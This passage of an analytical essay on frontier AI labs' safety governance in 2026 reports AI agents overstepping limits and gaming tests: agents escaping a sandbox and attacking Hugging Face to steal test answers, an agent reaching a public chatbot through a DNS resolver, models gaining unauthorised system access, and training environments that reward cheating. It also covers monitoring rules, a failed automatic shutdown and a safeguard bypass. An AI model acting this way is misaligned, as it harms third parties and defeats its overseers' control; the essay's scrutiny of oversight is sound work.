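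Another reason concerns incentives inside the company. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold leads to a costly pause, the people who decide have a motive to find that it hasn't. Removing the pause removes that motive and might produce franker reports, but it also means the company no longer has to pause when its staff report an unacceptable risk.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some now expect the company to work on safety only where doing so wouldn't interfere much with its business plans. Williams and Freund also disliked the policy change at first, but came to view it more favourably because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, promised more disclosure and been open about a commitment they had never expected it to honour. They still object that the company mostly sets its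 own goals and judges its own progress.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a footnote also let it loosen them whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's own thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

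Whether this counts as a broken promise depends on how one reads the footnote. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already put in place and withdrew the commitments that would have burdened it later, as people who trust only outside enforcement would expect. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued, had not yet arisen, so nobody will learn whether it would have paused under the old rule.

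### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, thousands of AI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off. Its monitoring at the time focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

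Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

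OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down, but different work stopped for different lengths of time. Press reports tended to merge the events into one two-week pause. The start date of that pause and the events of late September come from Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The other dates below come from OpenAI's statements of 7 and 18 August and its *Path to Astra* (2026).

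| 2026 | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research runs in which the most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet stop, then return case by case under new controls |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) stops for two weeks on the latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that does not meet the new security controls stops |
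| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold, while smaller training continues |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is at the Critical level and judges its safeguards sufficient for release, with some small experiments still on hold |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again after another escape |

Other research and customer product work continued throughout. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google and was expected to go public, so it had good commercial reasons to avoid these burdens.

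It is harder to judge whether the pause followed the framework. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, and 25 days after the first announcement it judged the safeguards good enough for release. This may satisfy the wording, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard, built the safeguards and decided that they met it.

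OpenAI also decided when the rule began to apply. Several specialists thought in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack had already reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the lower "High" level, and did not directly answer whether the models had reached Critical. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought they had on a plain reading of the definition, but conceded that it requires flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for argument.

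A similar dispute had arisen in February, when critics told Fortune that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections its framework required against a model working deceptively inside the company. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. In both disputes, the company interpreted an ambiguous rule in the way that let work continue.

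By August, though, the harm from following a wrong output (d in the override formula) had risen sharply, because a second public attack by OpenAI's models would have been much harder to excuse than the first. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that without a pause more of the company's researchers would have left. The case shows that OpenAI will accept delay after a serious accident, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with the same test results and no accident.

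One of the August rules resembles Toyota's line-stop cord. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They are therefore expected to stop when in doubt, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that it was dangerous in order to prevent it.

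The rule to stop within half an hour was tested within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this quickly, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours. The cause was a technical fault rather than a manager's refusal to stop the run, and OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models altogether while it fixed the gap. Still, a half-hour limit gives no protection when the shutdown equipment fails.

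### Anthropic's freezes and its delayed model

Anthropic's most informative account of operational pressure concerns the routine work of vetting training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. There are thousands of these, and some contain flaws that reward a model for cheating. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments and human reviewers decided what to do about them, but the reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

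Like the caseworker, these reviewers had a queue that grew faster than they could read it. In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old job, which made it harder for a manager to declare the work finished early.

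The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Like the Home Office's form, the change encourages agreement with the machine. But here the machine is raising an alarm, so the likely downside is wasted checking rather than a missed flaw.

These freezes began before Anthropic had its own accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests, because an outside company's test environment had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic then paused some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. In mid-August it said publicly that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, Axios reported. It described the partial pauses on 31 August. Both statements can be true, because pausing some environments is less than pausing a model, but people who read only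 the first would have thought that Anthropic had slowed nothing.

The larger step came in November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The extra time was for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the passage, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

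Amodei called six weeks very substantial, as American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would halve a three-month lead over a rival. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Before then, some investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

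Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's August pause in that Anthropic was not under pressure from a recent accident. But it is weaker evidence in that outsiders can't see the original schedule, and a company may start a huge training run late for ordinary reasons such as a chip shortage. The announcement also supported Amodei's argument, in the same essay, that the industry should slow down and governments should require testing. January will be a better test, because if the safeguards aren't ready by then, Anthropic will have to extend the delay or accept a lower standard than it set itself.

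The delay also complicates the dispute over the February revision. Anthropic slowed down on its own nine months after arguing that doing so could make the world less safe and removing the rule that might have required it. In its current policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. A company can therefore show restraint without a binding rule, but this depends on the judgment of whoever runs it, and a future chief executive could decide differently without breaking any promise.

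### The part governments played

No government ordered either company to pause training in August or November. OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Before the White House accord, federal officials were still working out how to review models ahead of release, and companies did not know how long a review would take or who would see the models.

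The US government had been far more forceful in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon reportedly found a way to bypass its safeguards and have it search for security flaws. On 12 June the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Fable 5 or the related Claude Mythos. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the weakness narrow, worked with officials on a fix and restored access on 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this should not become normal procedure.

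The Center for AI Safety's account of these episodes supports part of the case for outside enforcement, because Fable 5 had passed its developer's own checks before another company found a weakness, and the government's order took effect within days of the launch. But the order came without published standards, and both companies asked for a more predictable process. The order also concerned who could use a finished model. Neither restriction would have applied to the July tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because those tests took place inside the company.

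The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Outsiders currently learn of a pause when the company chooses to describe it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed pacing that was "predictable" and "verifiable".

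### What the public record leaves out

Put side by side, the main cases differ in who was asking for the delay.

| Case | Pressure | Who could say no | Cost of refusing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | A fixed launch date and a rival's event | Managers, after hearing from testers | A cancelled public launch | Testers finished in about a week, and OpenAI launched on time |
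| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good ratings from users | Managers, after hearing from testers | A later update | OpenAI launched, then withdrew the update |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2026 | Competitors and expensive future safeguards | The chief executive and board | Perhaps a long pause | Anthropic rewrote the pledge before it applied |
| Astra, 2026 | Competition, against the memory of an attack | OpenAI's leaders | Weeks of delay and more computing | OpenAI stopped some work, then resumed it |
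| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Competition and new shareholders | Anthropic's leaders | At least six weeks | Anthropic moved the start to January |

In the cases where work stopped, the company's leaders made the decision. None of these cases shows a tester or safety officer blocking a launch that executives wanted. This may be because it never happens, or because companies have little reason to announce that their chief executive was overruled.

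Leaks and announcements give a distorted picture of how often safety staff's objections succeed. Staff may go to a journalist when they lose an argument, but have no reason to when they win. Companies publicise the delays that make them look responsible and seldom describe the objections they rejected. Suppose that safety staff at two companies each raise 20 objections. Managers at the first company overrule four and agree to delays for the other 16. All four rejected objections leak, and the company announces four of the delays. Managers at the second company overrule 16 objections, of which four leak, and the company announces all four of its delays. The public sees four leaks and four announcements from each company, although the first accepted four times as many objections.

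Five well-known cases can show how oversight fails or holds, but not which is more common. Judging that requires the total number of objections, which is missing. A company could publish how many times safety staff asked for a delay and how many times they got one without revealing anything about its models.

### Dissent in late 2026

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches during his three and a half years at the company. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wants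 precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Both accounts can be true. Twelve launches in at most 42 months is an average of at least one every three and a half months, and a team can finish every required report at that speed while doing each one less thoroughly than it would like. Robinson's complaint is more about that loss of care than any particular broken rule, so the August pause does not address it.

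By August OpenAI had already lost other safety staff: its head of safety systems (Johannes Heidecke), its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams. People leave for many reasons, so departures alone don't show what a company did wrong.

Some employees who stayed were also uneasy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models that staff found hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and Mills did not survey the staff, so the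 article can't show how many employees agree.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the pretraining delay that Amodei described publicly six days later. The spokesperson also rejected a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI supports that point, saying that developers often run internal models without the safeguards they add for the public, and that outsiders have even less chance to test them.

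These employees have power that the caseworker lacks. A benefits office can replace her within weeks, but few people can do advanced AI research, and a rival would gladly hire most of them. If Freedman is right that OpenAI's pause helped to keep its researchers, the risk of losing them had become a reason to pause. That power weakens if the people who object most strongly leave first, or if AI systems take over more of the research.

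### Channels for raising concerns

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic also had a smaller problem with its exit agreements. In July 2024 a co-founder acknowledged that some had contained non-disparagement terms and said the company would not enforce these against anyone raising safety concerns.

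Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now rules out such terms wherever they could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the recipients they can choose from include an executive who does not answer to the officer responsible for the policy. If the report is about that officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt reached senior officials only because she kept sending them upwards, and a routine report to the board would have given them another route.

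This protects people much as a just culture would, but it covers only complaints that Anthropic has broken its policy. Before February, an employee who believed that the company was training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have argued that it was breaching its pledge to pause. Now the same employee may be describing a decision the policy allows. Removing the pledge therefore weakened the reporting channel too, although the written protections for staff who report are as strong as before.

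Access to information also limits who can object. Anthropic used to promise its unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with a few sensitive details removed. The company says it has grown and must guard some information more closely, which is reasonable given the risk of theft and espionage. But the policy relies on employees to notice if the public version hides something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted report.

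Hotlines and investigations do not stop work by themselves. An OpenAI team that can't clear a security alarm is expected to halt the run within half an hour. But when an Anthropic employee reports a breach of the policy, the reporting rules do not suspend the launch while the company investigates, so if an answer takes three weeks, the model may be in use before it arrives.
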